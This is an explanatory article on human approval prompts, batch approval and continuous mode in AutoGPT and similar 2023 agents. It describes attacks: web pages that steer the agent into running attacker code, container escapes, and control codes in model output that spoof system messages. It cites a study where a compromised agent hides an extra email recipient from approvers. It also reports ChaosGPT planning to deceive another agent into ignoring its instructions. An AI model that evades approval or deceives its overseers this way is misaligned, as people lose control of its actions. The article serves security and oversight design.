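# Human approval prompts, continuous mode and security flaws in AutoGPT and the agents of 2023

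## How the 2023 agents chose and carried out actions

AutoGPT is an open-source program that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, act on a person's computer. A chatbot leaves the user to act on its text, but AutoGPT carried out the model's text as commands. It searched the web, wrote files and ran small programs, one step after another, to pursue a goal the user had typed in at the start. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, uploaded it to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023. AutoGPT usually used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

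By default, AutoGPT stopped before each action and waited for the user to approve it. A setting called continuous mode removed this stop. Anyone who builds an agent (a program that takes actions on its user's behalf) has to decide which actions need a person's consent and what that consent protects against, and AutoGPT was an early public trial of this problem. Security researchers were testing the protection within three months of its release. Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) showed that text on a web page could lead AutoGPT to run an attacker's code, and that flaws in the program's isolation could then let that code reach the rest of the machine. The original program is now called AutoGPT Classic. According to AutoGPT's documentation, the developers will not update the outside code that Classic depends on or fix its security issues.

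### The agent loop

In that documentation, the developers summarize the design as having a language model "decide what to do over and over". After each action, the program adds the outcome to the next prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. This cycle is the agent loop. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs an ordinary program around it to do things like open a web page or save a file. The program describes the available actions to the model in words, then turns the model's answer into a real operation.

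The user began a run by giving the agent a name, a short description and a list of goals. The program copied these into a fixed template, which Weng (2023) reprints in the survey *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*. The template lists several constraints after the role and goals. The model may use only the commands on a numbered list, and it should save important information to files because its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words. Another constraint reads, in full, "No user assistance". The template then lists each command with its arguments, such as a web address or a file name, and gives general advice, including that every command has a cost and that the model should finish in as few steps as it can. By mid-2023 the user could instead type a single instruction, which AutoGPT expanded into the role and goals.

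The template ends with the format of the model's reply, which had to be in JSON, a text format of labelled fields that programs can read reliably. One part of the reply, "thoughts", held the model's current idea, its reasoning, a plan in short bullets, a criticism of its own approach and a sentence to pass on to the user. The other part, "command", held the name of one command and its arguments. AutoGPT displayed the thoughts and executed the command. A plan in the thoughts did not bind the model, which could put any command in the command field on the next turn.

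The program read the command and, if approval was on, waited for the user to approve it before running it. It then added the result to the conversation, along with the model's earlier thoughts and anything the user had typed, and sent this text back to the model with a request for the next command. The loop continued until the model chose the command that ended the task or the user stopped the program.

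In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer ran an early version of this loop by hand, pasting each result into GPT-4. The goal was to write a short story about flowers. GPT-4's first reply set out a seven-step plan, from research to an edited draft, then a cover image and a tweet to deliver the story. It also gave a command to search the web for types of flowers and their meanings. The developer passed back the result, a short list (red rose for love, yellow rose for jealousy). In its second reply, GPT-4 wrote that it now knew some meanings, dropped the research step from the plan and asked to start a second agent that would propose story ideas.

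The developer found that the early design did not pass the list of meanings to the second agent, which would have had to come up with story ideas without the research. Later, when there were eight ideas to choose from, GPT-4 put a Python program in its command. The program contained a score for each idea and picked the highest. According to GPT-4's reply, the scores came from another agent, the "Idea Evaluator". Because the scores were already written into the program, running it could not change the choice. The developer called this asking the model to guess. This is one person's record of one task, and the developer altered the commands along the way, but it shows that a turn of the loop could look methodical without adding anything.

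The template also instructs the model to make its decisions "without seeking user assistance", and the list of commands includes none for asking the user a question. (The forum developer added one, "ask", to a redesign of the prompt.) The model therefore never requested permission. The surrounding program imposed the approval prompt, which stopped the loop until the user answered. Whether the prompt appeared depended on the program's settings, not on the model's judgement of risk.

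### What the model could request

Positive Security lists twenty commands as available by default in AutoGPT 0.4.2, the current version in June 2023. Some groups of commands are much more consequential than others.

| Purpose | Commands |
|---|---|
| Search and read the web | google, browse_website, get_hyperlinks, get_text_summary |
| Read and change files | list_files, read_file, write_to_file, append_to_file, replace_in_file, delete_file |
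| Run Python programs | execute_python_code, execute_python_file |
| Examine or rewrite source code | analyze_code, improve_code, write_tests |
| Start and manage other agents | start_agent, message_agent, list_agents, delete_agent |
| End the run | task_complete |

The count of commands may be one too high for 0.4.2 as released. The release notes for the next version, *v0.4.3 alpha*, list replace_in_file as new, and Auto-GPT's own announcement also places it among the changes made after 0.4.2. The same notes list the removal of the three commands for examining and rewriting source code, which the developers judged redundant or better suited to plugins. The template that Weng reprints, from earlier in the spring, includes commands to copy a code repository, generate an image and send a tweet. None of these is in the default list for 0.4.2, though settings and plugins could still add commands.

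The web commands changed nothing on the user's computer, but they brought text written by strangers into the conversation that the model read. The file commands could change and delete files, but by default only inside one folder, the workspace. Starting another agent opened a second conversation with a language model, which received a task as text and sent text back. In the early template, this model was the cheaper GPT-3.5.

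The commands that ran Python could do nearly anything their environment permitted, while every other command did one thing that a user could look up in the list. A model that lacked a command for some purpose could write a program for it. Because two of the twenty commands were open-ended in this way, the list understated what the agent could do.

The developers disabled some commands by default. Users had to explicitly enable the command to download files and the two commands that gave access to the shell, the interface for typing instructions to the operating system and starting any installed program. In a later edition of the documentation, AutoGPT's *Configuration*, the setting that allows shell commands still defaults to False, and the setting that restricts file access to the workspace defaults to True. Users could also disable individual commands by name, and AutoGPT's official guide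 uses the two Python commands as its example. While Python stayed enabled, an agent could get around the download restriction, because a few lines of code are enough to fetch a file from the internet.

### Where the commands ran

How much damage a command could do depended on where it ran. In an early README (the introductory page of a code project), Auto-GPT's developers told users to copy the code into a folder and start it from their own terminal. This ran it on the host, the user's own computer, which held their personal files, passwords and programs. The developers recommended a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer, only for "tasks that require high security measures".

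A container is a lighter form of separation, an isolated environment on the host in which a program can use only the files and resources given to it. AutoGPT's users created containers with Docker. According to AutoGPT's setup instructions, one command starts the agent in a new container and removes the container when the agent stops, but leaves the agent's data in a folder. The separation is therefore deliberately incomplete, and its safety depends on what the configuration lets the agent reach outside the container.

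Some of the flaws that researchers found in 2023 have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, an identifier from a public catalogue of disclosed software flaws. CVE-2023-37273, for example, is an escape from AutoGPT's container that the developers fixed in version 0.4.3. Positive Security's demonstration relied on a wider weakness, the model's tendency to follow instructions it finds on a web page. Positive Security gives this weakness no CVE number and marks it as present in all versions.

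### Three sources of harm

The most common source of trouble is the model's own mistakes. Positive Security's researchers observed that AutoGPT could get stuck on a simple task, enter an infinite loop or lose sight of the goal. Weng attributes part of the trouble to the format of the model's replies, which can contain formatting errors or occasionally refuse an instruction, and much of AutoGPT's code went into parsing them. Weng adds that language models struggle to adjust a plan after an unexpected error. A user commenting on the release of version 0.4.3 thought it a clear improvement, but reported that from identical starting conditions the agent took different steps each time, sometimes coming close to success and sometimes falling far short.

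Such mistakes cost money even when they break nothing, since every turn of the loop is a paid call to OpenAI. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk of these programs. In the flower example, the mistake would have been public because the user had asked for a story and GPT-4 planned to post it on Twitter.

Hostile text from outside is a separate source of harm because someone intends the harm. The loop puts the user's goals, the model's thoughts and the contents of web pages into one conversation as text, and the model has to infer from that text whose instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore try to give the agent orders by writing a page that it will read. Plugins that connected the agent to incoming email would have given attackers another way to do this.

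The user's choices can also lead to harm. Kahn warns that an agent given a loosely worded request might buy something or make an appointment that the user never wanted. A malicious user can use a program that writes and executes code for fraud or a cyberattack. Users can also enable the shell, run the program on the host or switch off the approval prompt. In the early README, the developers held the user alone responsible in all these cases "for any decisions and actions taken".

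These sources of harm often combine in one incident. Positive Security's main attack began with hostile text, succeeded because the model mistook that text for instructions, and still needed the user's authorization, either for the single command or in advance. Distinguishing the sources helps because a remedy for one may not address another. For example, an attentive user may well catch a model's mistake at the approval prompt, but the prompt won't stop a user who wants the harmful result.

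### BabyAGI

BabyAGI, AutoGPT's best-known contemporary, had no approval prompt because of how its loop worked. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, published it within days of AutoGPT's release. His README in *babyagi* describes a script of 140 lines, 105 of them code, that works through a list of tasks in an infinite loop. The script takes the first task from the list and sends it to the "execution agent", which is a call to OpenAI's model with the overall objective, the task and some context from earlier results. It stores the answer in a database. It then calls the model again to propose new tasks based on that answer, and once more to reorder the list, before taking the next task.

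The user does not approve or refuse anything in these steps. They set an objective and, optionally, a first task, then start the script. Nakajima writes that it is "designed to be run continuously", and the only danger he mentions in running it that way is high API usage, which means a high bill from OpenAI. The README may leave out some features of the code, but it describes the loop step by step, so it is unlikely to omit an approval prompt that stopped the loop on every turn.

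This differed from AutoGPT's continuous mode because the execution agent returned only text. If the task was to email a customer, the model wrote something about emailing a customer, and the script stored it. Kahn confirms that Nakajima's original version "didn't actually execute its responses". Because it ran no commands, the user had nothing to approve except further spending, and a hostile text or a foolish plan could spoil the answers but not affect the computer.

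The abstract of Nakajima's first article on the system, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* reproduces, mentions a "security/safety agent" among possible improvements. This suggests a check by software rather than by the user. GPT-4 wrote the article from the code, so the phrase is weak evidence of what Nakajima himself had in mind. Kahn reports that by mid-April 2023 several other developers, including a team from the software project LangChain, had already built versions of BabyAGI that acted on the internet. In those versions, the lack of an approval step was no longer harmless.

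## What the approval prompt showed and what a yes authorized

Unlike those versions of BabyAGI, AutoGPT stopped to ask for approval. The wording of its question changed as the project developed. Old forks, or copies of the project on GitHub, preserve earlier versions because a fork that nobody updates keeps the README from the day it was copied.

### How the question changed

In the earliest of three such forks, Auto-GPT's developers tell users to type "NEXT COMMAND" after each of the agent's actions to "authorise them [Auto-GPT] to continue", or "exit" to leave. Taken literally, this means the user allowed the agent to continue without being asked to check the particular command that would run next. A comment that survived in the program's later code describes an even simpler prompt, where the user pressed Enter to continue or Escape to leave.

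A later fork preserves a README with four possible answers to the prompt. The user could enter "y" to authorize the command, "y -N" to run N commands in a row, "n" to exit the program, or feedback for the agent. A third fork, which can't be older than the demonstration video of 16 April 2023 that it includes, has the same choices. Its README numbers the two kinds of yes and the exit, and mentions feedback only in the sentence above the list. From the second fork on, the user authorized a command or a series of commands, and no longer just the agent's progress.

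The program printed a line headed "NEXT ACTION" with the command's name and arguments, and below it a line with the four choices. If the user pressed Enter without typing anything, the program rejected the input and waited again, so an accidental Enter could not approve a command. With speech mode on, a synthetic voice announced the name of the proposed command but not its arguments. A user who only listened would have learned that AutoGPT had proposed deleting a file, but not which file.

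### Approval, feedback, interruption and permission

An approval, in the strict sense, is an answer that lets the program run the one command now waiting, with the arguments on display, once. The "y" did this and nothing more. The program turned it into a standard request to the model for the next command, and at the next command it asked again. (The "y -N" answer is a different matter, because the user gives it before most of the commands exist.)

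Feedback did not authorize anything. The model could use the user's comment when it proposed another command, but it could also misinterpret the comment or follow it for only one turn.

Positive Security describes the default mode as one in which the user could authorize or decline each action, but "n" ended the whole program. A user who objected to one command and wanted the run to go on had to write the agent a comment. Yes was the easiest answer that kept the run going, since it took one letter, while an objection took a sentence and some thought about what the agent should do instead.

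In all three READMEs, the developers tell users of continuous mode to stop the program with Ctrl + C. The program is already acting by then, so the user has to be watching and notice the problem before the harm occurs, because stopping the program doesn't undo what it has done. At the approval prompt, the agent had already paused, and the user could take as long as they liked to decide.

Approval also differs from permission, which determines whether the agent can reach a resource at all. Microsoft makes this distinction in its documentation for an agent that maintains cloud applications. The agent's run mode determines whether it asks before acting, its permissions determine what it can reach, and it can act only if both allow the action. In the mode that requires review, an agent without permission to make a change asks the user first for consent to the action, then for temporary access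 on the user's behalf. It doesn't ask before reading something its permissions already cover.

AutoGPT's users set permissions in a configuration file before the run, and approving a command did not change them. If the model proposed to write a file outside the workspace, answering "y" did not lift the restriction. An approved Python program ran with whatever access its environment allowed, even if the user had in mind only the small task the model had described. AutoGPT also used the same form of prompt for every command, so users had the same four choices for a web search as for running an unknown program.

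AutoGPT also asked for approval outside the agent loop, with a warning before it loaded any plugin that was not on a list of allowed plugins. In the third fork's README, the developers tell users to review a plugin's code first, since it can run any Python and could steal their API keys (the passwords that give access to paid services). A yes let the whole plugin run, and it could then act without the user seeing its individual steps.

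### The command and its effect

The approval prompt showed the user the command's name and arguments, which were more informative for some commands than for others. The arguments below come from Positive Security's list for version 0.4.2.

| Command | What the user saw | What the user did not see |
|---|---|---|
| browse_website | The web address and the question the model wanted answered | The text of the page, which the agent was about to read |
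| write_to_file | The file name and the new text | Whatever the file held before |
| delete_file | The file name | The contents about to disappear |
| start_agent | The new agent's name, task and instructions | What the new agent would answer |
| execute_python_code | The code and a name for the file to save it in | The data the code would read, or anything it would download |
| execute_python_file | The file name | The code |

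The last row is the clearest case. Suppose a user asks AutoGPT to clean up a spreadsheet of sales figures. The model proposes to write a program called clean_data.py, and the user can read all of it before typing "y" because the program's text is one of the arguments. On the next turn the model proposes to run the file, and the prompt shows only the command execute_python_file and the name clean_data.py. The program fails, so the model writes a corrected version, which the user again sees in full, and proposes to run the file a second time.

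The two requests to run the file look the same on the screen, but they would execute different code. To know what the second yes authorizes, the user has to remember what was last written to the file, or open it and read it before answering. Memory is not always enough, because a Python program can rewrite other files as it runs, and AutoGPT did not ask about those changes. By the second request, clean_data.py could differ from every version the user had read.

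Separating the writing of code from the running of it also split one decision across two prompts. The first prompt showed the user the code before it could do any harm, and the second, which authorized running it, showed only the file's name. Positive Security observed that once the model had written a Python file, it very reliably chose to run it next, even when nobody had asked for that. A user who approved the writing because they thought a file was harmless until someone ran it would have been asked to approve running it one turn later.

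Version 0.4.1 introduced execute_python_code, which saved and ran code in one step. The approval prompt showed the user the whole program, allowing a better-informed decision. But a user who can't read Python learns little from the code, and a program can download more code as it runs, so the part that matters may never appear on the screen. The program's effects also depended on the files, the network and the environment at the time, and AutoGPT made no attempt to work them out in advance.

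Approval was the weakest safeguard for the most powerful commands, but it was still useful for a command such as delete_file, whose name and argument come close to describing its effect. A user who saw the name of a file they wanted to keep had all the information they needed to refuse.

### The plan on the screen

Above each request, the user could read the model's thoughts, including its plan. The plan was easier to follow than the command's arguments, and it seemed to show where the agent was heading, which the request did not. Positive Security's demonstration video shows the danger of relying on the plan. The researchers play a naive user who gives AutoGPT an instruction, reads its three-step plan, and trusts the agent to follow it. The user therefore authorizes several commands in advance, and the agent departs from the plan.

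The plan did not constrain the agent's later commands, because AutoGPT did not check them against it. The model wrote a new plan on every turn, after reading new material such as a search result or an error message. Short bullets also leave out the commands' arguments, so even an agent that follows "Summarize the website" has to choose later among many possible commands.

A plan can fail without hostile text. Positive Security found that AutoGPT tended to run a web search whenever it hit an error, even in tasks that didn't need the internet, and that this could easily derail the plan. A user who had approved a local job could therefore find the agent reading strangers' web pages a few turns later.

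The model's reasoning and plan also called for caution because the same model wrote the explanation and chose the command. If it had misunderstood the task, its explanation would reflect the same misunderstanding, and if a web page had misled it, the explanation could mislead the user too. The command's arguments were a better guide than the model's thoughts, because the program executed the arguments. For a while, though, even the way text appeared on the screen could be influenced from outside.

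### CVE-2023-37275

AutoGPT ran in a terminal, a window that displays plain text. Programs color this text by sending control codes, short sequences of characters that the terminal treats as instructions instead of printing. AutoGPT used colors to mark different types of message. According to *CVE-2023-37275* (2023), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), these included messages that were crucial for the user to review and control which commands ran.

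AutoGPT printed the model's thoughts without removing control codes from them. If a malicious website got the model to repeat such codes in its reply, the program decoded them along with the rest of the reply and sent them to the terminal, which interpreted them. Text from a web page could therefore look like AutoGPT's own messages. Positive Security feared that an attacker could fake a system message telling the user to authorize the next several commands.

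The researchers did not demonstrate a misleading message. They found it hard to make the model include a specific string in its thoughts, and between 7 and 14 June 2023 they tried without success to find a more reliable and extensive method. Their only screenshot shows a plan printed in green. The experiment confirmed only that outside text could reach the terminal as a control code, and they inferred from the mechanism that a misleading message was possible.

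GitHub, which assigned the CVE number, rates the flaw 3.1 out of 10, or low, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-37275* (2023), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. The rating reflects an attack that works over the network and needs no account, but is difficult and requires the user's participation. It counts a limited effect on the integrity of information and none on secrecy or availability. NVD's own analysts published no score. GitHub's low rating fits what the researchers achieved, but it is a weaker guide to the worst case, because a false message at an approval prompt could help an attacker get a far more harmful command approved.

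The fix filtered the control codes out of the thoughts before printing them. Positive Security reported the flaw on 14 June and says the fix was merged into the project's code on 27 June, one day before version 0.4.3 was released. Both databases list 0.4.3 as the patched version, but they reproduce the same description, so they count as one source.

Auto-GPT's release notes suggest that the filter first shipped in the next version, 0.4.4, where it is listed among the changes made since 0.4.3. The notes for the 0.4.3 pre-release list the fixes for the two other flaws that received CVE numbers but do not mention the filter. The developers tagged the pre-release on 27 June, the day of the merge, and 0.4.4 on 11 July.

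Both accounts can be true. The pre-release may have come a few hours before the merge. The developers also kept a stable version separate from their working version, and they may have copied the fix into the stable one by hand. A list of changes compiled from the working version would then have counted the fix as new at the next release. This is likely, and the finders had reason to know which release contained their fix because they had been discussing the flaws with the maintainers. But for anyone with an old copy, 0.4.4 is the first version that both the advisory and the release notes cover. Its notes also list a repair to the filter itself, which could receive an empty value instead of text.

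The filter blocked attacks that used control codes. The model's text still appeared in the same window as the program's questions, however, so a misleading explanation in ordinary text could still reach the user.

### Tying an approval to the action

Two problems remained. Part of what the user saw came from the agent, and the user approved only a command name with arguments. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), researchers at the company Sports Vision AI, address both problems in *Approve What, Exactly?*, a study of current agents. They argue that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and if it is bound to exactly the action that then runs. They call the second requirement effect binding.

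The reference design, ASU (Agent Step-Up), moves the approval out of the agent's program. A separate program, the gateway, runs on another computer and stands between the agent and everything it can affect, such as a mail server or a payment service. The agent sends the gateway a request, and a set of rules determines whether the gateway allows it, denies it or asks the user. Before asking the user, the gateway converts the request into a standard record called the effect descriptor (Δ), which contains the tool, the class of effect (such as read, delete, send or pay), every argument with its type, and every recipient, account, address or file involved.

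The gateway then computes a fingerprint of the record, h = H(JCS(Δ)). JCS writes out a record in a fixed way, so the same content always yields the same text, and H is a standard function that turns that text into a short code, the fingerprint. In practice, any change to the record changes the fingerprint. The user's phone displays a card that the gateway built from Δ. If the user agrees, the phone signs a message containing h and an identifier for this one approval. The gateway then executes the record it stored earlier and ignores any new version from the agent. If the agent sends different arguments after the approval, their fingerprint doesn't match h and the gateway refuses. Each approval works once and expires.

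The card is the trusted display. All recipients appear in its title, and the names the agent chose for its arguments appear only in a separate section, where they can't be mistaken for the gateway's labels. The gateway makes invisible characters visible and flags them, a more general form of the filter AutoGPT's developers added in 2023. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box labeled as possibly false.

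In one test case, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address. Its description of the action leaves out that copy but is otherwise accurate. Kodathala and colleagues gave this case to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card. Across 23 attacks, the models' refusal rate was 30 percent with the description and 98 percent with the card.

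The researchers also tested the designs on the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools. Every design in the comparison that bound the approval to the action completed all 97 without blocking a legitimate action. The user would have seen an average of 0.75 prompts per task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 across groups of tasks. Under AutoGPT's default, a task of ten commands meant ten prompts. The difference comes from the rules that let low-risk actions run without asking, not from the binding, and no approval protects the actions that run this way.

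The approvers in these 97 tasks were simulated by programs that mostly decide by comparing the card with what the task requires, so they naturally accept legitimate actions. The result is good evidence that the gateway's strict records don't break ordinary tasks, but poor evidence of how people would respond to the cards. The researchers had no human participants, and they state that none of their figures describe how often people catch attacks.

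The language models were less likely to approve requests. They also judged 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, refusing in 16 percent of cases when they saw the card but never when they saw only the agent's description. The test material caused most of these refusals, because the card displayed dummy text in place of a real message body. The models gave that text as the reason in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate falls to about 2 percent. A fuller display still gives an approver more to object to, and the researchers advise showing the body of a message in the form a user expects.

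Part of the benefit may not require a phone. In the same study, a trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the differences in the other three came from a feature for approving similar requests together. But no experiment included an attacker who controlled that computer's display, so the results could show little of what the phone adds. The card also protects only people who read it. Against a simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time with ASU, the same rate as with a card written by the agent. When the researchers removed the explanation, the rate fell to 5 percent.

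The word "effect" somewhat overstates what the design captures for programs like clean_data.py. Kodathala and colleagues' descriptor gives a file's full path, and the gateway flags code passed directly to an interpreter, but the descriptor, as they describe it, doesn't capture the file's contents. Two requests to run the same file would therefore produce the same card even if someone had changed the code in between. A gateway could tie the approval to one version of the program by adding a fingerprint of the file's contents to the record, but the user would still have to work out what that program does.

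## Batch approval and continuous mode

Kodathala and colleagues' fingerprint requires an action that already exists, with arguments a program can record. But AutoGPT also let users approve commands that the model had not yet proposed. They could approve the next N commands by typing "y -N" at the approval prompt (batch approval), or every command in a run by starting the program with --continuous (continuous mode).

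### Answering for the next N commands

An early copy of Auto-GPT's loop on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, shows how batch approval worked. When the user typed "y -3", the program set a counter to three and ran the displayed command, which lowered the counter to two. On each of the next two turns, the counter was above zero, so the program printed the model's new command and ran it without waiting. The counter then reached zero, and the approval prompt came back. The user had seen only the first of the three commands before approving them all.

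The program subtracted one approval after each command, whatever the result, so a script that crashed still used one up. Reading a file used one approval, and so did running unknown code. The code set no maximum for N, so a user who typed "y -1000" had something close to continuous mode without the warning that came with that mode.

If the program could read a badly formatted reply from the model but found no usable command in it, it sent the error back to the model and left the counter unchanged. If it could recover nothing from the reply, the early code ran the previous turn's command again. A user might have noticed the repetition at an approval prompt, but during a batch the agent could add the same text to a file twice before anyone could object.

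Batch approval did meet a real need, because it gave users a short break from the prompts. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) estimates that a call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds and a small task around fifty steps. Under the default setting, the user therefore had to answer fifty prompts over at least eight minutes, with too little time between them to do anything else.

### A three-step plan that goes wrong

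In the earlier example, a user wants a spreadsheet of sales figures cleaned up. The model has written clean_data.py and the user has read it. The plan on the screen now has three steps: run the program, check the cleaned file, and write a summary of the changes. The displayed command matches the first step, so the user types "y -3".

The program stops with an error because the environment lacks a code library it needs, and two approvals remain. With no cleaned file to check, the model issues a web search for the error message, as Positive Security found AutoGPT tended to do after any error. The model picks a search result, and the last approval goes to browse_website, with an address that nobody knew when the user approved the batch. The approval prompt then reappears.

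The user meant to authorize three operations on local files. Only the first ran, and it failed. The other two approvals were used on an internet search and on retrieving a stranger's text, which is now part of the conversation the model uses to choose its next command. AutoGPT stayed within its authorization, because "y -3" approves the next three commands rather than three steps of the plan, as the user had assumed.

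The next prompt may propose running code that the page recommended, and the user can still refuse it. After "y -5", the program would have run that code without another prompt. The user knows the first command in a batch exactly and can often guess the second, but has little idea what the fifth will be, because later commands depend on results that do not exist yet. Positive Security advises against using "y -N" at all. A milder remedy would have been to reset the counter after an error, which in this example would have brought the prompt back before the search, but the early code did not do this.

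### Continuous mode and its limit

Continuous mode removed both the approval prompt and the batch counter. An early copy of Auto-GPT's start-up code turned the mode off at every launch unless the user included the option. When the mode was on, the program announced it in red and printed a warning, then printed each command and ran it immediately without asking for confirmation.

A second option, --continuous-limit, set a maximum number of turns. The program checked the limit at the start of each turn and, once the run had used up its turns, printed a notice and stopped, whereas after a batch it went back to asking for approval. Unlike a batch, the limit also counted turns with an unusable reply.

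The limit was optional. The start-up code accepted continuous mode without a limit, but it showed an error message if a user set a limit without continuous mode, which would have been harmless.

Auto-GPT's *Usage*, an older page of the project's documentation, also describes a self-feedback mode, in which the model checked its proposed action against its goals. Users requested this check one turn at a time by typing "S" at the prompt, so it was unavailable when Auto-GPT ran without prompts.

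### Limits by number, type and place

AutoGPT had settings that limited the number of commands and others that restricted the type of command or where it could act, but none did both.

| Choice | What the user settled beforehand | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| "y" | One command and its arguments | The command's effect |
| "y -N" | The first command, and how many would run | Every command after the first |
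| --continuous | The goals | Every command, and how many would run |
| --continuous with a limit | The goals and the number of turns | Every command |
| Disabled commands | Which commands the agent could not use | How often, and on what, it used the others |
| Restriction to the workspace | Where the file commands could act | Which commands would run, and how many |

The older documentation page includes a setting for switching off whole groups of commands, such as those for running code or for working with code repositories. A user with the spreadsheet could have disabled the web commands and then typed "y -3". The second and third commands would still have been a surprise, but they could not have been a search and a stranger's page. (Python code could still have got around this rule, as it could around the download restriction.)

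These settings still applied in continuous mode. They were more useful for an unattended run than a limit on turns, because an agent can delete a file in a single turn, while disabling delete_file blocks that command for the whole run.

### Endless runs and their cost

Auto-GPT's developers write in the README that continuous mode is "NOT recommended" because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". An earlier fork has the same sentence with "not" in lowercase.

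An agent in continuous mode could run endlessly because the model had to choose the command that ended the task. Xiao cites several tweets from users whose agents were still stuck in a loop after a whole night. With the approval prompt on, the user could see a stuck agent repeating itself, and if the user had gone to bed, the agent waited and cost nothing. The prompt therefore also limited spending, though its main purpose was to let the user review commands.

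Xiao also estimates the cost of each step. GPT-4 could handle 8,000 tokens at a time (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Xiao assumes that every step used all 8,000, with 6,400 as input and 1,600 as output. OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, so a step cost $0.192 + $0.096 = $0.288, and a task of fifty steps cost $14.40. At ten seconds a step, an unattended loop would run 360 steps and cost about $104 an hour.

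That is close to a worst case, because commands take time to run, which slows the loop. The early code also limited the conversation to what the cheaper GPT-3.5 could handle, about half of Xiao's figure, and a comment in the code marks this limit as something to fix. The reported bills are smaller. The developers' earlier README put a full day of development at up to $20, and Analytics India Magazine quotes a Hacker News user who felt AutoGPT had "just wasted $10 of API access". Neither figure is for a night in continuous mode, and Positive Security warned that the mode could produce a sizeable bill in a short time.

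The best protection against high bills was to set limits or alerts on the OpenAI account, as the developers recommended, because these applied however the agent's loop behaved. There was no equivalent protection against unwanted actions. A spending limit can stop a long run of pointless searches, but an agent can post an embarrassing message on its first turn.

### The warning and the disclaimer

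Users of continuous mode could see the warning in the documentation and again on the screen at launch. The on-screen warning appeared after the user had typed the option, when the program was about to start. AutoGPT stopped to warn users before loading an unlisted plugin, but it did not stop before turning off all later approval prompts for commands.

Continuous mode was also easy to turn on. AutoGPT included a 38-byte script, *run_continuous.sh*, that started the program with the option already set. The early code also skipped the start-up questions whenever the user supplied a saved settings file, so a run with both the file and the option could go from launch to its first command without asking the user anything.

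The warning was accurate and named the right dangers, but it was less helpful about what to do. The section on continuous mode explains how to stop the program, but the advice to use a virtual machine for sensitive tasks is elsewhere in the README and does not mention the mode. In AutoGPT's later user guide, by contrast, the developers give users a condition to meet before lifting the workspace restriction. They advise against lifting it unless the program runs in an environment "where it couldn't do any damage", such as a container.

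The README's example of continuous mode in Docker came close to meeting such a condition. It ran the agent in a container that had access to the workspace folder, and it used only GPT-3.5. The developers presented it simply as a demonstration of how to add options to the command, so readers had to work out for themselves why this setup was safer.

The disclaimer, by contrast, dealt with who pays after something goes wrong. The developers offered the program "as-is" and asked users to assume all risks, including data loss and system failure. Users also agreed to indemnify the developers, which means covering the costs if a claim arose from their use of the program. These terms could make a careful reader hesitate, but they did not reduce the chance of harm during a run or protect third parties, such as someone who received a false message from the agent. It is uncertain how far a court would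 enforce terms that users accept just by running a program.

A stronger safeguard would also have had limits. AutoGPT was open source, and the approval prompt depended on a single condition in the loop, so anyone who knew a little Python could remove it. But many AutoGPT users were newcomers following installation instructions, and small obstacles would probably have made a difference to them. The developers could have required a limit on turns or allowed continuous mode only inside a container. Nakajima told Kahn that he communicates the risk of high costs clearly and urges others to do the same. Clear warnings are useful, but they work only on people who are willing to change their plans.

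### ChaosGPT

In the best-known run of continuous mode in 2023, the user went ahead despite an on-screen warning. On 5 April, an anonymous YouTube channel posted a video of ChaosGPT, a modified copy of AutoGPT. According to Inquirer's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023), the video opens with the line announcing continuous mode, followed by the advice against using it.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the user had set up the agent as a destructive, power-hungry and manipulative AI. Its goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, spread chaos, manipulate people and attain immortality. According to The Decoder, the agent ran on GPT-3.5.

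Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that the agent then searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. Later it started a second agent to do more research. That agent replied that it was focused only on peace, so ChaosGPT planned to deceive it into ignoring its instructions. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself. When Vice reported on the run, its only effect had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

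Continuous mode contributed less to this outcome than readers of the headlines might think. An approval prompt leaves the decision to the person who started the run, and here that person had also written the goals. With the prompt on, the user would presumably have typed "y" at each search and tweet, with the same result. Continuous mode made the video more striking, because the agent seemed to act alone, and it meant the user didn't have to approve each step.

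The run was harmless because the agent had limited reach and planned poorly. Vice's reporter judged that it could do little more than search and tweet. The Decoder also lists running code among its abilities, and if that is right, the run put the user's own computer at greater risk than humanity. Both outlets relied on a video by the person who set up the experiment, who chose what to show, but anyone could check the public tweets.

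### Early reactions and the number of users

A member of AutoGPT's Discord chat server shared the video with the comment "This is not funny", but Vice's reporter found it funny. In *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant pointed out that the agent was an ordinary copy of AutoGPT that would stop when somebody turned off the laptop. The participant was not scared, because most critical systems are password-protected and the agent had no special skill at breaking in. Others worried more about such agents in general than about this run. Etzioni told Kahn that it was easy to imagine scenarios in which they would be difficult to control.

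Cheung (2023), in *How AI would destroy humanity*, a newsletter from 10 April, claims that AutoGPT's recent virality was mostly about continuous mode. Cheung offers no figures, and the claim concerns what people were sharing, which may have little to do with how they ran the program. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, counted more than 119,000 views of the ChaosGPT video in its first week, but people could watch it without having a copy of AutoGPT.

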